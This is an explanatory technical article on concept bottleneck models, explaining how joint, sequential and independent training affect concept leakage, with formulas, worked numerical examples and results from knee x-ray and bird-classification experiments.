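# How joint, sequential and independent training affect concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

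## Concept bottleneck models, three ways to train them, and what leakage means

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. The concept encoder g takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list that people have named beforehand. The label head f then predicts the label from those values alone, so the whole prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). The vector of concept values, ĉ = g(x), is called the bottleneck because any information about the input must pass through it to reach the head.

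Researchers were already building models like this for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their example is a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with a model's help. An ordinary network computes the grade directly from pixels, so she can't tell whether a bone spur affected it. A bottleneck model first outputs values for bone spurs, joint space narrowing and similar findings, then computes the grade from those values. If she notices that a spur the model detected is an image artefact, she can correct its value and get a new grade. She can also change a value she thinks is right to see how much the grade depends on it.

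Both uses require the label to depend only on the named concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that if a side channel carries image information straight to the label, a single concept can't be cleanly corrected, because the side channel may carry its own version of the same finding. A strict bottleneck removes the side channel but doesn't guarantee that the "bone spur" value contains only bone-spur information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this to the training objective, which rewards each output for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, one output could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. How much extra information the outputs contain, and how the head uses it, depends a good deal on how the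 two parts were trained.

### Three training objectives

Training needs examples (x, c, y) that each contain an input, its true concept values and its label. A concept loss L_C measures how far the encoder's output for a concept is from its true value, and a task loss L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true label. Koh and colleagues combine the two losses in three ways.

In independent training the two parts have no contact before test time:

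$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here i indexes training examples and j indexes concepts. The encoder is trained on images and true concepts, without labels. The head is trained on true concepts and labels, without images or encoder outputs. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and each loss here depends on the weights of only one part, so it updates only that part. At test time, the head receives the predicted concepts ĉ instead of the true concepts c it was trained on.

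Sequential training keeps the same encoder, freezes it, and fits the head to its outputs:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

In sequential training, the head can adapt to the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. The gradient of the task loss stops at the predicted concepts ĉ, so the task labels don't influence the encoder.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

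$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Joint training is the only one of the three methods in which the task loss changes the encoder. The gradient of that loss passes back through the head and the predicted concepts ĉ to the encoder's weights. Training therefore pushes the encoder toward outputs that help the head predict the label, as well as toward the true concepts.

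Throughout, λ multiplies the concept loss, so a larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. As λ goes to 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the limit where λ goes to infinity. Almudévar and colleagues write β for this weight and use λ for an unrelated scaling constant, and some papers swap f and g. The size of λ is hard to compare across datasets because the formula sums over concepts. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for knee x-rays, which have 10 concepts, and λ = 0.01 for birds, which have 112. The concept term is therefore 10 times the average concept loss for the x-rays and 1.12 times for the birds, a much smaller gap than the hundredfold difference in λ. The two datasets also use different kinds of concept loss.

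### Soft, logit and hard concepts

Most concepts in this literature are binary, such as whether a bird has a red belly. For each concept, the encoder produces an unbounded score, the logit ℓ, which the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A designer can pass the head the probability (soft concepts), the logit (logit concepts), or the probability rounded to 0 or 1 (hard concepts).

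Rounding discards much of the information in a concept probability, since 0.97 and 0.55 both become 1. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* why that information can matter. The probability depends on how far the input lies from the surface that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, so it partly reveals where the input lies in the data. A head can use this even when the yes-or-no answer doesn't help at all.

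Probabilities and logits carry exactly the same information in theory, because the sigmoid is invertible, but a linear head can exploit that information much more easily when it receives logits. For example, logits of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, so the gap between the two inputs is 5 in logits but less than 0.01 in probabilities.

Representation and training regime are in principle separate choices. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, list soft models under all three regimes, while their hard models combine independent training with rounding at test time. In practice the two choices often change together. In the bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues, the independent head learns from true 0/1 values and the sequential and joint heads learn from logits, so comparing those three models also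 partly compares representations.

### Two datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets that Koh and colleagues prepared. The concept labels in the two datasets differ in a way that matters for leakage.

The first dataset consists of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), with 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Each observation is one knee at one visit, and its label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale. Radiologists had assessed most of the other findings only in patients with a grade of at least 2 in some knee at some visit, so the concepts could not separate most grade-0 knees from grade-1 knees. Koh and colleagues therefore merged these two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight of the 18 candidate concepts that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, hardening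 of the bone and joint space narrowing at various places in the knee. These concepts are ordinal (graded by degree) and vary even between knees of the same grade. The models treat the grade as a number, and error is usually measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), where 0.4 means a typical miss of about 0.4 grades.

The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not birders labeled each photo for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they often disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photos were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow photo that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Error on CUB is the share of photos for which the model predicts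 the wrong species.

The vote gives all birds of a species in the training data the same concept labels. A photo that hides the wings is still labeled "black wings", and a female gets the same plumage labels as a male. To fit such labels, an encoder sometimes has to work out something close to the species and infer the attribute from that, even if it is never trained on a task loss. It has much less need to do this for the knee concepts.

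### What leakage means

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate leakage with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Every animal has both, so the true concepts are useless for the task. But the encoder can output a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog. The head can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities, even though both concept predictions remain correct in every image.

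The standard measure of this is a conditional mutual information, which Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods*, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo both use:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In bits, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term, H(y | c), is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts. With equally many cats and dogs it is 1 bit, because knowing about fur and tail doesn't help tell them apart. The second term, H(y | ĉ, c), is the uncertainty that remains when the encoder's outputs are also known. If fur scores higher than tail for every cat and lower for every dog, the outputs determine the label, so the second term is 0 and the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the ordering matches the animal only nine times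 in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits and the leakage is 0.53 bits. Rounding the outputs turns every pair into (1, 1), so the second term returns to 1 bit and the leakage is zero.

Leakage is at most I(y; x | c), the label information that the input has and the true concepts lack, because the encoder computes ĉ from x and so ĉ cannot contain more information about the label than x does. Havasi and colleagues call a concept set complete only if this upper bound is zero. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They call a set incomplete whenever H(y | c) is above zero, which also counts randomness in the label that no image could resolve. By either standard, a complete set has zero leakage under the formula. If no two bird species share the same profile of 112 attributes, the true concepts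 determine the species and the formula gives zero for any encoder. This is one reason to experiment with shortened lists, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) does with 22 bird concepts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

Researchers have to estimate these entropies because they can't read them directly from a trained network. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together. They average the negative log-probability that each classifier gives to the correct label, then subtract the second average from the first. On synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, the estimates mostly fell when the leakage did. But a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier, so small estimated differences may be unreliable.

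### Present in the outputs, or used by the head?

The formula contains y, c and ĉ but not the head f, so it can show whether the concept outputs contain extra label information but not whether the head uses it. The literature often conflates the two. Mahinpei and colleagues describe leakage as something the representation encodes, whereas Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it in words as unintended information used for the prediction, but then use the formula above to measure it.

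The distinction matters when comparing independent and sequential training, which share the same encoder. Given the same inputs, both produce the same ĉ, so I(y; ĉ | c) is identical for the two models. Any difference between them must come from the head, which sequential training fits to the encoder's outputs and independent training fits to the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues more generally that no property of the concept outputs alone can establish how a model will respond to corrections. The example is a hybrid model, whose bottleneck has unlabelled outputs alongside the concept outputs, so the extra information can be kept separate from the concepts. Yet hybrid models trained only on the joint loss have responded poorly to corrections, because nothing in that loss makes the head rely on the concept outputs.

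### Instruments for detecting it

A concept oracle is a label head trained and tested on true concept values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, use it as the reference for how well the concepts alone can predict the label. It has the same head as an independent model but receives c instead of ĉ at test time, so it makes no concept errors. If a bottleneck model still predicts the label better than a well-fitted oracle, ĉ must carry label information beyond the concepts themselves, and the head must be using it. A model that leaks can still do worse than the oracle, because its concept errors may lower accuracy more than the leakage raises it. The oracle is hard to beat when the concept list is long and nearly complete, so Margeloiu and colleagues ran the comparison with a single concept at a time.

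Full replacement works on a finished model. The tester overwrites every predicted concept with its true value, leaves the head alone, and measures task accuracy again. (Verghese and colleagues treat it as the endpoint of a series in which a user corrects one concept, then two, and so on.) Overwriting wipes out anything extra that the concept outputs contained. A head that treated the outputs as plain concepts should now do about as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the score S_int is the shortfall:

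$$S_{int} = A_{ref} - A_{full}$$

A_ref is the accuracy of the reference head trained on true concepts, and A_full is this model's accuracy after full replacement. If the reference head gets 95% right and the model gets 80%, S_int is 0.15. A value near zero means the model's head predicts from true concepts about as accurately as the reference head does.

A high value is harder to interpret because leakage is only one possible cause. A head trained on logits cannot take a 0 or a 1 directly, and the logits for those probabilities are infinite. Koh and colleagues instead use the 5th percentile of each concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They suspect that this substitution partly explains why their sequential and joint bird models respond less to corrections.

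The remaining two scores go back to the outputs and take the concepts one or two at a time. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a predicted concept reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for what concepts reveal about each other. Apart from any rescaling of the information terms, for k concepts they are

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\big[I(\hat c_j; y) - I(c_j; y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ICL} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big[I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j) - I(c_i; c_j)\big]$$

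where I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Espinosa Zarlenga's version of the interconcept comparison pairs a predicted concept with the true value of the other one, I(ĉ_i; c_j), which rests on the same idea.

These scores can detect leakage that the conditional formula misses. Suppose a knee counts as severe exactly when it has both bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and each finding occurs in half of all knees, independently of the other. The concept set is complete, so I(y; ĉ | c) is zero. Now let the encoder's spur output be 0.95 when both findings are present, 0.85 when there are spurs alone, and 0.1 otherwise, while the joint-space output is accurate. The true spur value supplies 0.31 bits about severity. The spur output supplies all 0.81 bits, so its excess is 0.5, and CTL, averaged over the two concepts, is 0.25. The two outputs also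 share 0.5 bits where the true findings share none, which makes ICL 0.5. A head could predict severity from the spur output alone, and a radiologist who corrected the joint-space value would then not change the prediction.

The raw differences can also be negative, because a badly predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true concept does. When the differences are averaged, one concept's deficit can cancel another's excess. Like the conditional formula, neither score contains f. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for several architectures, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. An energy-based variant had near-perfect scores of 0.002 and 0.000 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

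## How joint training puts label information into the concept outputs

In joint training, the gradient for each concept output has one term from each loss. For a single training example, the derivative of the joint loss J with respect to the output for concept j is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat c_j} = \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat c_j} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{C_j}}{\partial \hat c_j}$$

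The sum consists of the task term and λ times the concept term. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, carries the whole sum back to the encoder's weights.

Only joint training uses the task term to update the encoder. In independent training the term is zero, because ĉ_j doesn't appear in the head's loss, and in sequential training the encoder's weights are already fixed when the head trains.

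The task term can easily be the larger of the two. Take a binary label and a binary concept, cross-entropy for both losses, and a linear head that reads logits. The derivative with respect to the logit ℓ_j is then

$$(\hat y - y)\,w_j + \lambda\,(\sigma(\ell_j) - c_j)$$

where ŷ is the predicted probability of label 1 and w_j is the head's weight on the concept. Suppose the concept is present and the encoder gives it 0.95. The correct label is 1, the head gives that label 0.7, and its weight on this concept is −0.5. The task part is +0.15. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the concept part is −0.0005. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this step lowers the score of a concept that is present. The concept part can never exceed λ in size, because σ(ℓ_j) − c_j lies between −1 and 1. It can outweigh the task part only once the label predictions have become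 good enough for the task part to shrink.

Koh and colleagues present this as an advantage of joint training, since the model can refine its version of the concepts to suit the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the same freedom less favourably, because the learned concepts can drift from their intended meanings.

A developer can also train both parts at the same time and block the task term with a stop-gradient, which passes values forward but no gradient back. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses one to make a joint model approximately sequential, for agents that choose actions from concept estimates in a simulated cooking game. The agents earned about the same reward with and without the stop-gradient, which suggests that the joint agents didn't need distorted concepts to play well. This doesn't rule out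 leakage in their concepts, and performance dropped very slightly when true concept values replaced the estimates.

In *AC-MIL*, Sultan, Hansen and colleagues (2026) use a stop-gradient to prevent leakage in a model that grades the quality of heart MRI scans. Only the concept losses train the branches for sharpness and two other quality concepts. But the task gradient still reaches the image features that these branches share with an unlabelled branch, so the separation is incomplete. The ablation study never removes the stop-gradient, so it can't show how much leakage the stop-gradient prevents.

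### The concept loss requires sufficiency, not minimality

The concept term doesn't keep other information out of the outputs. Almudévar and colleagues make the reason precise by separating two properties. An output is sufficient for its concept if it contains all the available information about that concept. It is minimal if it contains nothing else, which they write as

$$I(\hat c_j;\, x \mid c_j) = 0$$

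A concept output is minimal if anyone who already knows the true concept learns nothing more about the image from it. Minimizing the concept loss makes outputs more sufficient, but no term in the joint loss makes them minimal. If a spur output is 0.90 for left knees with a spur, 0.91 for right knees with a spur and 0.10 for all other knees, it identifies spurs perfectly, but it also reveals whether a knee with a spur is a left or a right knee.

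When the concept output is a single probability, using it to carry extra information raises the expected concept loss, but the increase can be arbitrarily small. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the probability that the concept is present given the image, and any other value raises it. An encoder could in principle store a description of the whole image from the sixth decimal place onward and barely change the loss.

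Almudévar and colleagues tested for such extra information with computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. The label was the object's shape, and they left some other properties of the scene off the concept list. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about a missing property the model's internal outputs removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. For orientation, which was unrelated to the label, the share was 42.7% in an ordinary network and 20.6% in a jointly trained bottleneck model. The concept loss had not removed all of this information, even though it didn't help the model predict the label.

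Their remedy adds noise to each output and penalizes its squared distance from a target that depends only on the true concept. For a binary concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This reduced the orientation figure to zero. It worked much less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, where the corresponding figure for task-related attributes fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% at the strongest setting.

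In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize the total information that the concept outputs contain about the image. That total includes information about the concepts, so the strength of the penalty needs tuning. In a jointly trained bird model with soft concepts, one version of the penalty raised task accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. These gains alone don't show that leakage fell, because leakage can also raise accuracy.

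### Why a small shift lowers the joint loss

The missing requirement leaves room for leakage, and the task term supplies a reason to use it. Let p be the best prediction for a concept, meaning the share of otherwise indistinguishable images in which the concept is present. If the encoder outputs p + δ instead, the expected cross-entropy rises by approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The increase in loss has no linear term in δ because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. At p = 0.9, a shift of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0006, and a shift of 0.001 raises it by about 0.000006.

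The label loss is generally not at a minimum there. If it falls at rate a as the output moves in the helpful direction, the shift saves about aδ, and the joint loss changes by

$$-a\delta + \frac{\lambda\,\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

When δ is small enough, δ² is negligible compared with δ and the total is negative. This holds for every finite λ, although the shift that lowers the joint loss most gets smaller as λ grows. The encoder that minimizes the joint loss is therefore usually not the one that predicts the concepts best.

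The argument has two conditions. First, p must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a concept is certainly present, lowering its probability from 1 costs about δ, not δ², so a small shift pays only if a is greater than λ. (With squared error, which the knee models use, the expected cost is exactly δ² everywhere and this exception disappears.)

Second, the head must already respond to the output, since otherwise a is zero. If the outputs are identical for both labels and the head does not respond to them, neither part can lower the loss by changing alone. Random starting weights normally prevent this, because they make the head respond at least slightly to every input.

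### The fur-and-tail example with numbers

Havasi and colleagues describe how their cat-and-dog classifier's concept predictions get slightly worse while its label predictions get much better. An example with invented numbers shows how uneven this exchange is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the labels mark fur and tail each as present in 90% of the images of either animal. Suppose also that nothing in the images reveals which 10% lack each mark. The best concept prediction is then 0.9 for both concepts in every image, so the head can only guess the animal.

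Suppose the encoder outputs 0.91 for fur and 0.89 for tail when it detects a cat, and 0.89 for fur and 0.91 for tail when it detects a dog. The head subtracts tail from fur and multiplies the result by 250. Its logit for "cat" is therefore +5 for cats and −5 for dogs, so it assigns the correct animal a probability of 0.993. The losses below are in nats (computed with natural logarithms), and the concept loss is the sum over both concepts.

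| Outputs for a cat (fur, tail) | Concept loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90 | 0.6502 | 0.693 |
| 0.91, 0.89 | 0.6513 | 0.007 |

The shift raises the concept loss by 0.0011 nats and lowers the label loss by 0.686 nats, so it reduces the joint loss unless λ exceeds about 615. A λ above that threshold would rule out only this particular shift. If the encoder halves the shift and the head doubles its multiplier, the label loss stays the same, the increase in concept loss falls to a quarter, and the threshold rises to about 2,500.

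All four outputs still round to 1, so concept accuracy stays at 90%. But Ragkousis and Parbhoo point out that after joint training, the probabilities no longer match the encoder's true confidence. Here a user would read 0.91 and 0.89 as slightly different degrees of certainty about fur and tail, when the difference encodes the species.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) plotted models' outputs for one of two binary concepts in a small classification task. The hard model's outputs were mostly near 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model was uncertain. A joint soft model with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy, but its outputs formed additional clusters that depended on the label and on the other concept.

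CycleGAN, an image-translation network, also encodes information in small variations, though it is trained with a quite different loss. Chu and Zhmoginov (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps to turn a photo into a realistic map and then recover the photo from the map. Maps contain far less detail than photos, but the network stored the missing detail in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (2026), black dots on a white roof reappeared in the recovered photo even though that part of the map looked plain grey. This shows that gradient descent can find encodings too faint for a person to notice, but it doesn't indicate how much a concept model will leak, because CycleGAN's loss explicitly rewards recovering the photo.

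### What limits the shift in practice

The head in the example needs weights of +250 and −250, and most training setups discourage weights that large. Weight decay adds a penalty, commonly 0.0001/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For this head the penalty is 6.25 nats, about nine times the reduction in loss from the leak. But training can settle on a larger shift and smaller weights. With λ = 1, outputs of 0.97 and 0.83 and weights of ±24 reduce the label loss to 0.034. The concept loss rises by 0.073 and the weight penalty is 0.058, so the total loss is still much lower than without the leak. With this weight decay, no combination of shift and weights in the example lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 225.

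Noise also means that the encoder needs a larger shift to convey the label. If each output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the original shift lets the head identify the animal in only about 61% of images. An encoder can bring this back to about 98% by shifting the outputs to 0.97 and 0.83. With logits, which have no upper bound, it could scale everything up until the noise hardly matters. This is one reason to combine noise with a penalty, as Almudévar and colleagues do.

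The noise must also remain when the head reads the output. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which the concept did not help predict a binary label. A classifier that read the soft concept outputs still reached 85.6% accuracy. When they switched neurons off at random during prediction and averaged the outputs over repeated passes, accuracy fell only to 83.7%, because averaging cancels much of the randomness and leaves the leaked signal. When they rounded each output before averaging, accuracy fell to 49.7%, about chance. Their encoders learned from concepts alone, so leakage might be harder to remove from a jointly trained encoder, which can adapt to the noise.

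The head's capacity also limits leakage, but only weakly. A head that can't amplify small differences can't use small shifts in the concept outputs. However, joint training fits the encoder to the head, so a powerful encoder can do the difficult part of the computation and output the answer in a form that a simple head can use. In the fur-and-tail case, the head only needs to do a subtraction.

### Why logits make leakage cheaper

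The outputs 0.91 and 0.89 become 2.31 and 2.09 when expressed as logits. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.22, so the head needs weights of about ±22 instead of ±250. The concept loss is unchanged, but the weight-decay penalty falls from 6.25 nats to 0.05. The penalty is now small enough that leaking label information lowers the total loss.

Logits also weaken the exception for concepts that are certainly present. The cross-entropy for a present concept is ln(1 + e^−ℓ), which is 0.0067 nats at a logit of 5 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8. Moving between these two logits changes the concept loss by less than 0.007 nats, but a head with a weight of 3.3 can turn the difference into a gap of about 10 in its own score. A head that took probabilities as input would need a weight of nearly 1,600 to produce the same gap. At higher logits the loss changes even less, by under 0.00005 nats between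 10 and 13, and a weight of 3.3 still produces the same gap.

A bird experiment by Koh and colleagues fits this account. They trained two joint models with the same λ, one with a head that took logits as input and the other with a head that took probabilities. The logit model misclassified 19.9% of photos and the probability model 22.4%, but the probability model responded better to corrected concepts. They suspect that the sigmoid makes optimization harder. Both differences would also be explained if label information leaks more easily through logits, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Parisini and colleagues, who measured leakage directly, found more of it in logit models.

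### What strengthens the incentive

Leakage can reduce the label loss by at most the amount that remains when the head receives only accurate concepts. If that amount is close to zero, the task term is small and leakage can barely reduce it. Leakage can reduce the loss more when the head, for whatever reason, cannot predict the label well from the true concepts.

Missing concepts encourage leakage in joint training. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of classifying reptiles without a concept for scales. The encoder can detect scales in the image, and joint training rewards it for passing that information through the outputs for other concepts. The fur and tail example is an extreme case, because the listed concepts don't help with the task at all and leakage can recover the full 0.693 nats. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive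 and developers can't easily tell in advance which concepts a task will need.

Verghese et al. and Makonnen et al. both class leakage as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easier signal than its designers intended. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts affect neural networks in general and that merging the two problems obscures where shortcuts come from. The reptile example supports keeping them separate. Scales are real evidence about the class and would remain so on new images, unlike a typical shortcut such as a background that happens to accompany one class in the training data. The problem is that the model encodes the information about scales in the output for a different concept.

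A head that is too simple creates the same incentive even when no concept is missing. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two findings is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The two findings determine the label, but a linear head can't represent an "exactly one" rule. Given the true concepts, it can do no better than assign both labels a probability of 0.5, so its loss is again 0.693. An encoder that recognizes both findings can get around this by varying its confidence. Suppose the head takes logits as input. When both findings are present, the encoder gives each a score of 5, and when both are absent, −5. When only one is present, it gives that finding 20 and the other −5. The two scores add up to 15 if the label is 1 and to 10 or −10 if it is 0, so a linear head can predict the label from their sum. Every concept prediction is still correct, and each output adds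 less than 0.007 nats to the concept loss. The CTL score would register this leak, but I(y; ĉ | c) would be zero because the concept set is complete.

Parisini and colleagues tested both conditions and found more leakage in most of their comparisons, whether they removed concepts or paired a linear head with a non-linear rule. Designers often choose linear heads so that people can read the weight on each concept. But when the true rule isn't linear, joint training can move the part the head can't express into the encoder, where the head's weights don't show it.

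## Experiments that expose leakage under joint training

If joint training puts label information into the concept outputs, a joint model should still predict the label unusually well with few concepts. Researchers test this by deleting concepts until the true values of the remaining ones predict the label poorly. They then train a joint model on the shortened list and compare it with a concept oracle for the same list. If the joint model predicts the label more accurately than the oracle, its head must be using leaked information.

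Training with a short concept list also makes leakage worse, because it leaves more label loss for leakage to remove. The results therefore show that joint training can cause leakage, but a model with a full list may leak much less. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this problem by shortening the list after training. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label and starts with the least relevant ones. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on the model's predicted values, and takes the difference between their F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses). This difference reflects leakage in the full model, but it can't show whether the model's own head uses the extra information, because the new classifiers replace that head.

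### One knee finding at a time

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues shortened the bottleneck of knee x-ray models to a single concept. They trained models for each of the ten concepts under all three training regimes. The joint models used λ = 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had chosen. The table gives the error in the predicted severity grade (RMSE, lower is better), averaged over five random starts. All standard deviations were below 0.01.

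| Concept in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
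| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error is lower than the oracle's on every concept, by between 0.11 and 0.36. Cutting the concepts from ten to one raises the joint model's error by at most 0.08 and the oracle's by at least 0.43. With one concept, the joint model's error is close to the 0.441 of the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained on the same x-rays without any concept loss.

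The joint model's error also hardly depends on which concept it gets. Its two lowest errors, 0.44 and 0.45, occur with concepts 10 and 8, which are among the least useful to the oracle. If the head relied on the named finding, its error should be lower for more useful findings, as the oracle's is.

The concept list had to be short for the comparison to reveal leakage. With all ten concepts (last row), the oracle's error is 0.16 and the joint model's is 0.42, so the comparison gives no sign of leakage.

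### How much of the gap comes from joint training?

A badly fitted oracle is unlikely to explain this result, although it would make any model look good by comparison. The oracle has one input with a handful of possible values, so a small network can easily learn its best prediction, which is the average severity grade for each value.

The sequential and independent results in the table are harder to explain away. The sequential model beats the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and ties on the other. The independent model beats it on six, three of them by only 0.01. Neither model's encoder received severity grades during training. The independent model and the oracle have the same head, so on those six concepts the head does better with predicted values than with true ones.

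Margeloiu and colleagues point out that each encoder output is a continuous number, while the concept it represents is usually categorical or binary. For example, two knees may both be graded 1 for joint space narrowing, although one is much closer to grade 2. An encoder can output 0.8 for one and 1.4 for the other, and the head can predict a higher severity for the second. The oracle receives 1 for both, so it can't use this difference.

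The knee annotations are coarse and noisy enough for this to matter. Koh and colleagues cut fractional grades such as 1.4 down to whole numbers, because the fractions recorded change over time and can't be read off a single x-ray. Two radiologists read each x-ray for the severity grade and for joint space narrowing, and a third settled certain disagreements. A single radiologist read the other findings. An encoder trained with squared error learns the average annotation that similar x-rays received, which smooths out some of the individual errors, so its output may measure the finding better than the annotation does. This is still leakage under the formal definition, since the output contains more information about the label than the recorded concept does, but most radiologists would probably not object to it.

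A second feature of the annotations is more problematic. Koh and colleagues entered a zero wherever radiologists had not assessed a finding because the patient's disease was too mild, so a mild bone spur in an unassessed patient counts as no spur. To reproduce those zeros, an encoder has to learn something about the overall severity of the patient's disease, even when it trains on the spur concept alone.

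Neither process needs a task gradient, so the sequential model's improvement over the oracle roughly indicates their combined effect. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error is 0.69 for the oracle, 0.68 for the independent model, 0.64 for the sequential model and 0.47 for the joint model. Compared with the oracle, sequential training reduces the error by about 0.05 and joint training by about 0.22. Errors of this kind aren't strictly additive, but most of the joint model's advantage seems to need the task gradient. Finer measurement of the named finding can't explain that advantage either, because each of the ten findings would then have to predict severity almost as well as the whole x-ray does.

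Margeloiu and colleagues do not report concept errors for the one-concept models, so it is unclear how well the single output still predicted its concept. At λ = 1, the output might have remained a decent bone-spur score that also carried information about severity, or it might have become mostly a severity score.

### Which concepts the head relies on

For the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues kept all 112 concepts and tested whether each model's head relied on the same concepts as the oracle. They scored each concept's importance to each prediction using Integrated Gradients, which divides a prediction among its inputs by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. They then computed R² between the scores of different models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

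Agreement with the oracle was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Agreement between the sequential and joint models was only 0.07. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the models use predicted concepts as stand-ins for label information.

This is weaker evidence than the knee table because many bird attributes overlap, so two heads can weight them differently and reach the same predictions without any leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how closely two oracles trained from different random starts agree, which would be a useful baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga later made a similar check with 22 bird concepts and found that two independent models with different random seeds shared, on average, 4.45 of their five largest weights for each species. That suggests heads trained on true concepts are fairly consistent, although 22 concepts leave less room for overlap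 among concepts than 112 do.

Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at which parts of a photo the encoders responded to. For "wing pattern", both the joint and independent encoders responded to the entire bird. For "leg color", neither responded to the leg. Since the independent encoder had the same problem, the task gradient can't be the only cause. The majority vote probably contributes, because it rewards an encoder for recognizing the species. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models.

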